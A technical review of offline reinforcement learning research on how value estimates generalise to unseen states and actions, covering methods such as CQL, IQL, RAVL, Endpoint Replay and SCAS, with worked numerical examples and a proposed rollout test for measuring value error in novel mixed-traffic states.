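Research on feature overlap in offline learning has mostly dealt with unseen *actions* in recorded states. The values of these actions can enter the training targets. In *Reining Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Representation Distinction*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2023) try to stop updates on recorded actions from raising the values of unseen ones.

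If only the last layer is updated, training on one state changes another state's value in proportion to the dot product of their feature vectors. In the example above, the dot product of the familiar state's features, (3, 1), with themselves is 10, and with the unseen state's features, (3.1, 0.9), it is 10.2. An update on the familiar state would therefore change the unseen state's value slightly more than the familiar state's value. If the two feature vectors were perpendicular, their dot product would be zero and the unseen state's value would not change.

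Ma and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pushes features towards being perpendicular:

average of |φ(s, a) · φ(s, π(s))|,

where a is the recorded action and π(s) is the one the learned policy would take. This can go too far. Once the policy has learned to act much as the recordings do, the two actions are nearly the same, and forcing their features apart makes the values jump between neighbouring actions. The researchers therefore train another network to propose actions with deliberately lower predicted values, and gradually switch to separating the policy's actions from those.

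Adding only the first term to soft actor-critic, a standard method for agents that can collect new data, produced much higher returns on two HalfCheetah datasets, although nothing explicitly lowered the value estimates. The full method raised CQL's average score over nine robot datasets from 76.6 to 84.5. But Ma and colleagues also changed CQL's own penalty in that test, so separating the features may not account for the whole gain. For TD3+BC, an offline method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, the average rose only from 76.1 to 78.1.

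Reducing the overlap between state-action pairs in general may matter more than choosing which actions to separate. On six datasets, a method with several value networks averaged 64.7 by itself, 98.4 with the full feature separation, and 96.3 with DR3, an existing technique that reduces the overlap between consecutive pairs.

Ma and colleagues also trained networks on expert HalfCheetah recordings and compared their features for 300 state-action pairs, 100 each from expert, medium and random policies. With the full method, 94 per cent of an expert pair's nearest neighbours were also expert pairs, up from 87 per cent with the first term alone. For pairs from the medium policy, 38 per cent of the neighbours were expert pairs under both versions. This figure would be about a third if the features did not distinguish the three policies. The medium policy probably visits different states as well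 as taking different actions, so this is the paper's closest evidence about unseen states. It suggests that the features of medium and expert pairs still overlapped considerably.

The method might not help in mixed traffic. Its loss compares two actions in the same state, so a network could satisfy it with features that depend strongly on steering and not at all on vehicle type. Perpendicular features also only prevent a value from spreading to an unseen input, without supplying the correct value for that input.

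### When generalising to nearby actions helps

Preventing all generalisation has a cost, because the best action may be missing from the recordings but close to one that is there. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* analyses what happens to the value of such an action ã when the network takes a small training step on a recorded action a in the same state. Under certain continuity conditions, and if ã is close enough to a, its value changes by approximately

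C₁ × [target for ã − Q(s, ã) + C₂ × ‖ã − a‖],

where C₁ is between 0 and 1 and C₂ is a bounded constant. The target is the one that ã would have had if it were in the dataset. The value of ã therefore moves roughly towards its own correct target, with an error that depends on the distance between the actions. Suppose Q(s, ã) is 5, its target is 8, the distance is 0.05, C₁ is 0.5 and C₂ is 4. The value rises by 1.6, whereas a step of the same size towards the correct target would have raised it by 1.5.

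The method built on this result uses two estimates of the next state's value. It gives weight λ to the best value among actions close to the recorded ones, and weight 1 − λ to the best value among the recorded actions themselves. Even if the network generalises badly to the nearby actions, the resulting values exceed those learned from recorded actions alone by at most

λεKγ / (1 − γ),

where ε is the largest allowed distance from a recorded action and K is the steepest rate at which the value can change with the action. For ε = 0.1, K = 10 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 99 when λ is 1 and about 25 when λ is 0.25. In the experiments, the learned values grew with λ and sometimes diverged, and moderate settings earned the best scores.

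The benefit depends on the recordings. When the researchers added their method to SQL, an offline method that learns only from recorded actions, its score on mediocre Hopper recordings rose from 75.5 to 97.7. On a mixture of mediocre and expert recordings, it fell from 111.8 to 110.4. An agent has little to gain from considering other actions if the recorded ones already include excellent ones.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization*, define "nearby" geometrically. For a given state, they take the actions recorded in the most similar dataset states, form their convex hull and add a margin around it. Their practical algorithm avoids computing the hull. It adds a little noise to the policy's action, separately adds more noise to it, and averages the two resulting Q-values. If Q̃ is that average and V is a value learned from recorded actions,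 the target uses

V + λ(Q̃ − V)

as the value of the next state.

The 2024 paper describes its method as reducing the discount factor for generalisation errors from γ to λγ. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, λ limits how much of an error enters each target, but whatever enters still passes to earlier states with the full discount factor γ. If Q̃ is too high by 4, with λ = 0.25 and γ = 0.99, the error adds 0.99 to the target one step earlier and can still add 0.98 to the one before that. A small λ therefore gives less protection over a long task than discounting errors by λγ at every step would.

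They also varied the amount of noise on eight datasets, and an intermediate amount did best on seven. On two large mazes, for example, the average score was 45.9 with the least noise, 58.6 with the intermediate amount and 40.1 with the most. This supports limited generalisation, although the method's overall advantage over the 2024 method is small. Its reported total score is 1,199.4 against 1,182.8 on fifteen robot datasets, and 445.8 against 439.4 on six mazes.

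Neither paper tests values in unseen states. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* does not analyse them, but notes that the analysis would be similar. That seems plausible for a vehicle in a slightly different position. But replacing a car with a bicycle is a much larger change, and the return need not vary smoothly with it. The geometric definition has a similar weakness. The recorded states most similar to a state with both cars and bicycles contain only one or the other, and the actions recorded there may be poor choices in mixed traffic.

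### Values that leak through walls

Agents that learn to reach many different goals provide more direct evidence about *states*. Their value function estimates how easily the agent can get from a given state to a given goal. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) plots these values for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. An ordinary network gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line but on the other side of a wall. For example, if each step gives a reward of −1 and the route around the wall takes 40 steps, the correct value is −40, but such a network might output a value closer to −2.

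To find the cause, the researchers swapped the networks of two training methods: temporal-difference learning, which had used an ordinary network, and constrained optimisation, which had used a *quasimetric* network. A quasimetric network's outputs behave like travel distances, in that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, but the way there can be longer than the way back. The quasimetric network reduced the leaks in temporal-difference learning. Constrained optimisation with the ordinary network was unstable in training and failed to learn useful values.

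Kang, Kim and Oh conclude that the type of network, not the training objective, prevents the leaks. The network's role is well supported, but the objective may also contribute. In the mazes, the quasimetric network still performed better with its original objective than with temporal-difference learning.

Their own network computes the value as a distance between learned features of the state and learned features of the goal:

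V(s, g) = −‖φ_S(s) − φ_G(g)‖.

This ties values to features even more closely than a weighted sum does, because a large weight in the last layer can no longer give very different values to states with almost the same features. By the triangle inequality, the values of two states for the same goal can differ by no more than the distance between the states' features. If two places on opposite sides of a wall have values of 0 and −40, their features must be at least 40 apart.

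With temporal-difference learning, this network raised the robot's success rate in a large maze from 16 to 52 per cent. In a giant maze it reached only 1 per cent, so better generalisation was not enough there. The complete method, which also plans through intermediate goals and discourages abrupt changes in value, had the best success rate on 20 of 22 datasets. The new network did not always beat an ordinary one. Under another temporal-difference loss, its success rate at moving a single cube was 54 per cent at one setting and 5 per cent at another. The ordinary network's rates at the same settings were 32 and 24 per cent.

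The leaks resemble the roundabout problem because familiar parts can appear in an unfamiliar pairing. A dataset of short walks may contain both the place behind the wall and the goal, but no walk from one to the other. The comparison isn't exact, because training also pairs recorded states with goals drawn at random from the whole dataset. The network may therefore have trained on a pair and still value it wrongly, because the bootstrapped target failed to correct the mistake. The researchers examined value maps, success rates and the order of values along good routes, but did not measure the value error on pairs kept out of training.

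### Distinguishing overlap from an average

If mixed traffic gets its values from overlapping features, the network should process it much like some particular kind of familiar traffic. If the output falls back on an average, the input should lose its influence, as Kang, Setlur and colleagues found with unfamiliar images. Three measurements could distinguish the two:

| Measurement in mixed traffic | Overlapping features | Fallback on an average |
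|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest familiar state's features | Small | Not necessarily small |
| Strength of the input signal in later layers | About the same as in familiar traffic | Smaller |
| Effect of changing one element | As in the familiar traffic it resembles | Weaker, whichever element changes |

A feature distance is hard to interpret on its own, because multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing w by 10 makes every distance ten times as large without changing any of the values. Researchers could compare the distance between a mixed state and its nearest familiar state with the distances between familiar states that have clearly different returns.

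The length of the final feature vector can be misleading too, because biases in earlier layers contribute to it even if the input has lost its influence. A better measure is the length of Wφ at each layer, which leaves out the bias added there. If this length shrinks sharply across the layers in mixed traffic, that supports the average as the explanation.

For the third measurement, researchers could also move one vehicle closer to the agent in both all-car and mixed traffic. Changing a vehicle's type is not enough, because a single change already turns all-car traffic into mixed traffic. If moving the vehicle lowers the value by 1 among four cars, a network that represents the mixed state like the all-car one should also lower its value by about 1 in mixed traffic. A network whose input signal has shrunk to a fifth should lower it by only about 0.2. If the value does not change even among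 four cars, the network may have learned a flat function from successful drives, and this measurement cannot separate the two explanations.

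## What offline training corrects and what it leaves alone

A training method could lower the values for mixed traffic, whether they come from overlapping features or from an average. CQL lowers some values that the data do not support, a strategy known as *pessimism*. But it lowers the values of unrecorded actions in recorded states, and mixed traffic is an unrecorded state.

### What the CQL penalty lowers

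Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the squared loss of Q-learning. One version of the combined loss is

α × mean over recorded states of [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q̄(s)] + ½ × mean of [Q(s, a) − target]².

Here Q̄(s) is the average value of the actions recorded in state s, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so the penalty is roughly the gap between that value and Q̄(s).

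Suppose every recorded driver braked in a certain four-car state. The network gives braking a value of 3.5, which matches its target, and gives accelerating, which nobody tried, a value of 5. The penalty is

log(e^3.5 + e^5) − 3.5 = 1.70.

If the value of accelerating fell to 2, the penalty would be only 0.20. With α = 1 and a step size of 0.1, one step on the penalty lowers the value of accelerating by 0.08 and raises the value of braking by 0.08. The squared loss then pulls the value of braking back towards 3.5. Accelerating has no target, so its value keeps falling, though more and more slowly.

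The penalty depends only on the differences between the actions' values. If the two values were 13.5 and 15, the penalty would still be 1.70. Only the squared loss sets the overall level of the values in a recorded state, and neither term applies to a mixed state.

Updates on recorded states can still change the values in mixed traffic through shared weights. Suppose 80 per cent of each change carries over to a mixed-traffic state, each action has its own output weights, and the earlier layers stay fixed. The value of accelerating there falls by 0.064 and the value of braking rises by 0.064, so their average stays the same. The penalty can therefore carry over to a new state without correcting an overestimated return.

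Kumar and colleagues deliberately left unseen states out of the penalty because the training targets do not use those states' values. They prove that, with a large enough α, the average value under the learned policy is no higher than the true one in any state in the dataset, although the values of individual recorded actions can still be too high. The guarantee does not cover states outside the dataset, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may encounter such states when it acts. This explains why CQL could fail to correct an overestimate in mixed traffic, but not where the overestimate came from.

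In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) aim to make CQL less pessimistic by using targets that span several steps of a recorded trajectory. This keeps the values closer to those of the recording policy. These targets also come from recorded states, so they add no direct information about mixed traffic.

### Learning without unseen actions

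Implicit Q-learning (IQL) keeps unseen actions out of the targets altogether. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a separate state-value function V on the Q-values of recorded actions, with the loss

weight × (Q(s, a) − V(s))².

The weight is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below. With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions. With a higher τ, V moves towards the best of them. If drivers chose two actions equally often in a state, and the actions are worth 1 and 5, V is 3 for τ = 0.5, 3.8 for τ = 0.7 and 4.6 for τ = 0.9. The Q-function then learns from the target

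r + γV(s′).

In the chain of states A, B and C, where the recordings contain only *go*, an unsupported value of 20 for *quit* at C raised ordinary Q-learning's estimate for *go* at B to 18. CQL would lower the 20. IQL leaves it in the network but computes V at C from the recorded action alone, which gives 10, so *go* at B gets its correct value of 9. The 20 doesn't affect the policy either, because the policy learns by copying only recorded actions. Training weights each one by exp(β(Q − V)), where a larger β favours the better actions more strongly.

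An IQL agent in mixed traffic chooses actions with its policy network, without using its learned values. A wrong value would therefore not directly cause a crash, but the policy network was not trained on mixed traffic either.

### When unseen states enter the targets

A target is reliable only if the network has learned the value of the next state. In a complete recording it usually can, because each next state is also the starting state of the following transition. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that truncated recordings can be an exception. If training treats the end of each 12-step roundabout drive as a cut-off, the target for the last step uses a state from which no transition starts. But that state still contains only cars or only bicycles, and similar states probably occur earlier in other drives.

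The problem is more serious in *model-based* methods, which learn to predict the environment and then generate extra experience. They usually start from a recorded state and generate only a few steps, because prediction errors build up. Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if the agent can reach it on the last generated step but no earlier, whatever actions it takes. Training then uses the state's value in targets but never updates it.

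Suppose every generated run starts at A and lasts two steps. The agent can reach C, but the run stops before it can act there. If the network values C at 20 when the correct value is 10, the error of 10 passes back as 9 at B and 8.1 at A. More runs of the same length would not correct this, since none of them includes an action at C.

Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the real simulator. Existing methods penalise uncertain predictions, on the theory that prediction errors are the main problem. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears and performance should improve. Instead it collapsed on most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets. These are some of the normalised scores, including those of Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), the method they propose:

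| Dataset | Uncertainty penalty, learned model | Uncertainty penalty, real simulator | RAVL, real simulator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

Other measurements also suggest that the problem lies in the learned values. Without a penalty, the Q-values on one Walker2d dataset grew beyond 10¹⁰, although the generated rewards stayed below 10 per step and were no higher than the real ones. In a simple two-dimensional task, the agent ignored the rewards and learned to head for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Inserting the correct values at edge-of-reach states solved the problem completely, although such states made up only 0.4 per cent of the states in training.

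RAVL trains several Q-networks, usually ten, and uses their lowest value estimate for the next state in each target. The networks disagree more about edge-of-reach states than about others, so taking the minimum lowers the targets for transitions into those states. The older penalties seem to have worked partly by accident, because predictions also tend to be uncertain far from the data. But one of these penalties correlated only modestly with the disagreement among RAVL's networks, between 0.27 and 0.49 on three datasets.

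These experiments show that leaving a tiny share of states untrained can ruin the values of all the others. They do not explain the roundabout result, because mixed traffic never appears in a training target.

### Discarding data can have the same effect

An agent that collects its own data can create the same gap by discarding some of it. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to shrink the store of past transitions, typically a million, that a Q-learning agent trains on. If the agent keeps only every tenth transition, most next states no longer have a stored transition that starts from them. Panahi and colleagues expect the value of such a state to drift towards that of a nearby state that is still in training.

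The three-state chain shows why this can be harmful. Suppose the agent keeps the transitions from A and C but discards the one from B. The target for A is then 0.9 times the value of B, which training no longer updates directly. If generalisation gives B the same value as A, the only stable value for both is 0, because 0 is the only number equal to 0.9 times itself. If B instead takes on the value of C, the estimate for A rises to 9, above the correct value of 8.1.

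Endpoint Replay avoids this by joining transitions. It would store one two-step transition from A to C, with a total reward of 0 and a discount of 0.9² = 0.81, and the transition from C. The value of A becomes 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The store is no larger than before, but every state that appears in a target now has a stored transition that starts from it.

Panahi and colleagues recorded 1,000 transitions from a trained agent in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles. They trained networks on all the data for 1,000 updates, then switched to about 100 transitions. One group of networks then trained on isolated single steps and the other on connected ten-step transitions, with the same next states in both. Over the following 7,000 updates, the connected transitions led to accurate values for those next states, while the values learned from isolated transitions diverged. The results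 are averages over 100 runs.

The same happened to agents that kept playing. After switching to a store of 1,000 transitions, agents with connected transitions recovered from an initial drop in returns, while agents with isolated transitions got worse and the errors in their targets kept growing. On 12 Atari games, Endpoint Replay with a tenth of the usual storage did better than the full store in six games, about equally well in one and slightly worse in five.

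The researchers also found that keeping the next *state* in training was crucial, while having the target use a recorded *action* in that state mattered less. Unseen states did more damage in this setting than unseen actions, which offline research has concentrated on. However, the agents were still collecting new data, which could have corrected some of the errors about actions.

### Learning from another agent's data

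Accurate targets are not always enough. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney trained Q-learning agents in pairs. An active agent played the game, and a passive agent with different starting weights learned from the same transitions in the same order. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally did much worse when it had to play.

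The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average. A slight overestimate of a rare action is enough to make the passive agent choose it, and the agent may then reach states that the data hardly covers.

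When the passive agent used the active agent's predictions in its targets, its overestimates disappeared but most of the performance gap remained. Bootstrapping therefore made the errors larger but was not their main cause. The gap shrank much more, and closed in some games, when the passive network copied the active network's outputs directly. The target for a recorded transition covers one action, while the outputs also show how the other actions compare.

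In another test, Ostrovski and colleagues stopped training an agent partway and used it to generate data for an identical copy, which continued training. The copy's performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games, even though it had started with good weights and was learning from its own earlier behaviour. It also collapsed when it learned from actual returns without bootstrapping. The values it learned from those returns were accurate for typical actions and wrong for rare ones.

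The gap became much smaller when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50 per cent. When an agent plays for itself, it sees the states its mistakes lead to. On the roundabout, its own experience would include crashes, but still no mixed traffic.

### Pessimism with the right pattern

The two-jointed arm showed that very inaccurate values can still produce good behaviour in new states. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that the *pattern* of pessimism matters more than the amount. Their theorem concerns an extremely wide network that learns a given set of pessimistic Q-values, and it relies on these conditions:

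- Each state that the best policy meets in testing is a transformed copy of a training state, such as a rotation of it.
- The transformations do not change the correct Q-values.
- The training states already include a complete smaller set of transformations, such as the four quarter turns.
- The pessimistic values are the same for every training copy of a state.
- The value of the best action exceeds the values of worse actions by a sufficient margin.

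The network then chooses the best actions in testing with high probability. Weltevrede and colleagues say this holds for any amount of pessimism, but their proof does not fully support that. The margin it requires depends on the magnitude of the training values. They replace this with the magnitude of the correct values, on the grounds that pessimistic values are lower. But a lower value can have a larger magnitude, as −9 does compared with a correct value of 1, so the required margin may grow with the pessimism.

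The experiment with the arm is more reassuring. These are the average returns over 50 runs, out of a maximum of 1, in the four training orientations and in new ones:

| Largest underestimate | Symmetric values, training | Symmetric values, test | Asymmetric values, training | Asymmetric values, test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
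| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Asymmetric values that were at most 0.1 too low led to worse test returns than symmetric values that were up to 10 too low. Increasing the symmetric pessimism helped at first, probably because it widened the gap between good and bad actions. In the last row, the asymmetric networks also failed in training, so poor generalisation only partly explains their test return of 0.23.

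A simple example shows how asymmetric pessimism can create *optimism* in a new state. An agent starts somewhere on a circle. One action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and two idle actions do nothing. With γ = 0.9, idling is worth 0.9. Suppose the training values for the two idle actions are too low by different amounts at the four quarter points:

| Position | End the episode | First idle action | Second idle action |
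|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

At all four points, no value is too high and the agent acts correctly. But the idle values trace a circle of their own as the position changes. A network that continues this pattern to 45° gives the second idle action a value of about 1.11. This is more than the reward of 1, so the agent idles and earns nothing.

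The recordings for an offline method are rarely symmetric, so Weltevrede and colleagues also tested ways to impose symmetry. They trained IQL on recordings from a single orientation. One approach added rotated copies of the observations when training the policy. Another used a *consistency loss*, which penalises the policy network for giving different outputs for an observation and its rotated copy. These are the average test returns over 20 runs:

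| Recordings | No rotation | Rotated copies | Consistency loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed quality | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The results for CQL were similar. Both approaches train the policy on orientations that are missing from the recordings, but the researchers must know the symmetry beforehand.

One known symmetry on the roundabout is that the order of the listed vehicles does not matter. A network might take the shortcut of relying only on the first vehicle's type, and training on reordered lists would not remove this shortcut because all four vehicles have the same type. A network built to ignore the order could not use the shortcut, but it could still incorrectly estimate how cars and bicycles affect each other.

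### Steering back to familiar states

Mao and colleagues train the policy to return to familiar states, using a method called SCAS. They add random noise to a recorded state s to create a nearby state ŝ. A learned model M predicts where the policy's action would lead from ŝ, and training reduces the distance between this prediction and s′, the recorded state that followed s:

exp(α[V(s′) − V(s)]) × ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖².

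The exponential gives more weight to transitions that lead to better states. With α = 5, for example, a transition to a state valued 0.2 higher than the current one gets a weight of 2.7, and a transition to one valued 0.2 lower gets 0.37. The agent therefore learns to return specifically to good familiar states.

Using the same settings for every dataset, SCAS scored a total of 810 on 12 robot datasets, compared with 719 for IQL and 709 for CQL. On six maze datasets, SCAS scored 411, IQL 392 and CQL 218. To disturb the robots during tests, the researchers also added noise to their actions for up to 40 steps. SCAS consistently earned higher returns than CQL and the other two methods tested, and its performance fell less as the disturbance grew.

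These results concern the policy. SCAS trains its Q-function with the usual loss on recorded transitions, so it does not correct the values at the noisy states. However, its Q-values stayed close to actual returns on two Hopper datasets where the values of ordinary Q-learning diverged. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the policy choosing fewer unseen actions, whose values would otherwise have entered the targets.

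SCAS suits a robot that a gust of wind has pushed slightly off course. It is less suitable for mixed traffic, because adding a little noise to a list of four cars does not produce a list of two cars and two bicycles. Mao and colleagues note that discrete settings would need a different way of altering states. Even with one, the agent could return to familiar traffic only by getting away from some of the vehicles.

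### Which changes reach unseen states directly

The methods differ in whether they train anything at an unseen state, and in whether they train a value or a policy there:

| Method | Direct effect at states outside the recordings |
|---|---|
| CQL and IQL | None |
| Separating the features of recorded and unseen actions | None |
| Endpoint Replay | Keeps untrained states out of the targets drawn from older data |
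| RAVL | Lowers targets that lead to states with uncertain values |
| Consistency loss | Trains the policy at transformed states |
| SCAS | Trains the policy at noisy states |
| The agent's own experience | Trains values at the states the agent reaches |

Only the agent's own experience provides actual returns from new states, and the agent has to be able to reach those states.

Researchers could instead apply a penalty to mixed traffic by taking recorded four-car states and changing two of the cars into bicycles. These altered states have no recorded actions, so the CQL penalty would lose the term that raises the values of recorded actions, and the remaining term would lower the value of every action. Values in mixed traffic would then no longer match those in familiar traffic, but they would fall as much before a safe drive as before a crash.

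## Measuring value error on unseen states

Lowering the values for mixed traffic makes sense only if they are too high. The Bellman error can't show whether the values are too high, but with a simulator, researchers can measure the value error directly. They put the agent into unseen states, let it act, and compare the returns with the predicted values.

### The rollout test

A *rollout* is one run of the agent from a chosen state. A basic test has five steps:

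1. Define the unseen states by a rule that doesn't depend on the agent's predictions or results, such as "two cars and two bicycles, all visible", and check that the training data contains none of them.
2. Pick familiar states for comparison, ideally with the vehicles in similar positions.
3. Record the network's prediction for every state.
4. Run many rollouts from each state, using the policy whose return the network should predict.
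5. Average the returns for each state, with the same rewards, discount factor and horizon as in training, and subtract the average from the prediction.

For Q-learning, the policy in step 4 is the greedy one. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines Q(s, a) as an overestimate if it exceeds the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the greedy policy of the same Q-function. Q-learning is meant to estimate the best possible return, not the greedy policy's return, but the two would be equal if all its values were correct.

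A short rollout leaves out later rewards, so it can make a correct prediction look wrong. With a reward of 0.7 per step and a discount factor of 0.8, driving on forever is worth 3.5, but a 12-step rollout returns only 3.26. A correct prediction of 3.5 would then look 0.24 too high. If training treats the twelfth step as a true ending, the correct value is 3.26. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rollout needs about 460 steps before the remaining rewards make up less than 1 per cent of the value.

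The measured error also depends on the number of rollouts per state. In the earlier example where 64 of 100 drives succeed, the return from a single rollout differs from the correct value of 2.7 by about 1.0 on average. With 100 rollouts, the average return is typically within about 0.1 of the correct value. These chance errors largely cancel when researchers average signed errors over many states, but not when they average absolute errors. Researchers can therefore use few rollouts per state to test whether values are too high overall, but they need many to test how wrong individual values are.

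Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, ran a test of the first kind on two simulated robots. They averaged the value estimates over 10,000 states and compared this average with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. A standard method's estimates were clearly too high. But the episodes started from states in the agent's stored experience, so the test covered only familiar states.

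### A worked example

Suppose researchers test four familiar and four unseen states, with enough rollouts that chance hardly matters:

| State | Prediction | Average return | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar 1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | +0.2 |
| Familiar 2 | 4.9 | 5.0 | −0.1 |
| Familiar 3 | 4.2 | 4.0 | +0.2 |
| Familiar 4 | 3.7 | 3.6 | +0.1 |
| **Familiar average** | **4.6** | **4.5** | **+0.1** |
| Unseen 1 | 4.7 | 1.0 | +3.7 |
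| Unseen 2 | 4.6 | 2.6 | +2.0 |
| Unseen 3 | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.4 |
| Unseen 4 | 4.3 | 1.6 | +2.7 |
| **Unseen average** | **4.5** | **2.5** | **+2.0** |

The average prediction is only 0.1 lower in unseen states than in familiar ones, while the average return is 2.0 lower. The *bias*, or average signed error, is 0.1 in familiar states and 2.0 in unseen ones. The average absolute error is larger, at 0.15 and 2.2 respectively, because some predictions are too low and partly cancel out the overestimates in the bias. The familiar states provide a baseline, which the roundabout plot lacks.

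A network with a large bias may still know which states are better than others. Spearman's rank correlation measures this by comparing two orders. It is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n states without ties, it is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a state's two ranks. The familiar states have the same order by prediction and by return, so their correlation is 1. The unseen states rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by prediction but 4, 2, 1, 3 by return. The squared differences add up to 14, which gives −0.4.

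Four states are far too few for a real test, since 9 of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of −0.4 or lower. Researchers should also calculate the correlation separately for each group. For all eight states it is 0.38, even though the order is perfect in one group and poor in the other.

The cause may be that the network predicts something close to an average in unseen states, since its predictions there range only from 4.3 to 4.7, compared with 3.7 to 5.6 in familiar states.

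### Choosing the wrong comparison

CQL's values are deliberately pessimistic, which makes their errors easy to misjudge. Suppose CQL predicts 3.0 for a mixed state from which an expert would earn 5.0 but CQL's own policy earns 2.0. The prediction looks cautious compared with the expert's return, but it is 1.0 too high for the policy that will actually drive. If CQL's policy earned 3.4 instead, the error would be −0.4. CQL is designed to produce this kind of underestimate, so averaging absolute errors would wrongly count it as a failure.

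Another mistake is to test only the states that the agent reaches. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, compared average predictions with the discounted returns from every state their Atari agents visited. This suited their aim of finding out whether values are too high in normal play. In mixed traffic, the same method would give most of the weight to successful drives. If 36 of 100 drives crash after 2 steps and the other 64 last 12 steps, only 72 of the 840 visited states, about 9 per cent, come from drives that crash. Testing from a fixed list of starting states with equal weights avoids this.

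The choice of actions can also create a bias. The greedy action is often the one whose value the network overestimates most. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that if m actions are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by

(m − 1) / (m + 1)

on average. With five actions, this is 0.67. A test of greedy actions alone would therefore find overestimates even if the network's errors averaged zero over all actions.

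They also illustrate how this affects unseen states by fitting curves to correct values at a few sampled states. A more flexible curve passed through every sample but was less accurate between samples, so the highest estimates there were further above the true value. The samples contained no noise and the fitting used no bootstrapping, so values in unseen states can be overestimated without either.

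### Early tests in games and simulated robots

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured value error in unfamiliar states with a deep Q-network that plays Amidar. In this maze game, the player earns points by covering stretches of track while avoiding five enemies. They distinguish three kinds of state:

- *On-policy* states are the ones the agent meets in normal play.
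- *Off-policy* states are ones it could reach by acting differently.
- *Unreachable* states are ones that no sequence of actions leads to, although the game could continue normally from them.

The researchers got off-policy states by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or by having it take over from a human player or another agent. For unreachable states, they built their own version of the game. Before play began, they removed or moved enemies, added a stretch of track, marked up to four stretches as already covered, or changed the player's starting position.

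An agent that collects its own data may have visited off-policy states during training, so only unreachable states, such as those with mixed traffic, are certain to be new.

The value errors were small and roughly symmetrical around zero in normal play, but the network always overestimated values in off-policy and unreachable states. When the researchers marked stretches as covered or moved the player's starting point, the agent mostly stood still and often failed to cover a single stretch. Agents trained on these two kinds of board earned 77 and 90 per cent of the normal reward, so the boards were not much harder. This check was less informative for boards with fewer enemies, where the agent trained on them earned only 14 per cent.

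The states with the worst overestimates were further from the training states in last-layer feature space than the others were. The network therefore distinguished them from familiar states, so overlapping features are unlikely to explain those overestimates.

Witty and colleagues also found that value errors were larger where rewards were lower, and they infer that choosing good actions is related to estimating values correctly. This is weak evidence, because even a network that always outputs 5 would show this pattern. Its error is 5 minus the return, which is larger where returns are lower. Witty and colleagues also divided the errors by the rewards before comparing them, which strengthens the pattern.

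Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, measured returns and not value errors, but parts of their method would suit a test of values too. They split the simulator's random seeds, which determine the starting state, into training and test seeds. In Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position depends on the seed. These are some of the average scores on 100 test seeds, where higher (less negative) is better:

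| Training seeds | Normal starting states | Starting states multiplied by 10 | Starting states multiplied by 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −101.1 | −97.2 | −110.3 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −54.7 | −64.5 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −51.4 | −58.9 |

Agents trained on five seeds did almost as well on the normal task as agents trained on 100. When the researchers added four more boxes and told the agent which one to hit, even agents trained on 100 seeds overfitted. Larger multipliers put the arm in increasingly unusual starting states. Measuring value errors as the multiplier increases could show whether they grow gradually or jump at some point. This would not test new combinations, though, because it only makes the starting state more extreme.

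Zhang and colleagues also tested memorisation with random rewards. They divided the states into three regions and, with a chosen probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1. The numbers differed between starting states, so there was no general rule to learn. Agents trained on one seed learned the random rewards, but agents trained on 100 seeds could not, and learned the real reward as long as some of it remained. Agents can therefore memorise rewards when their experience varies very little, but the test doesn't show that they memorise when the rewards follow a rule.

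### Value networks in language models

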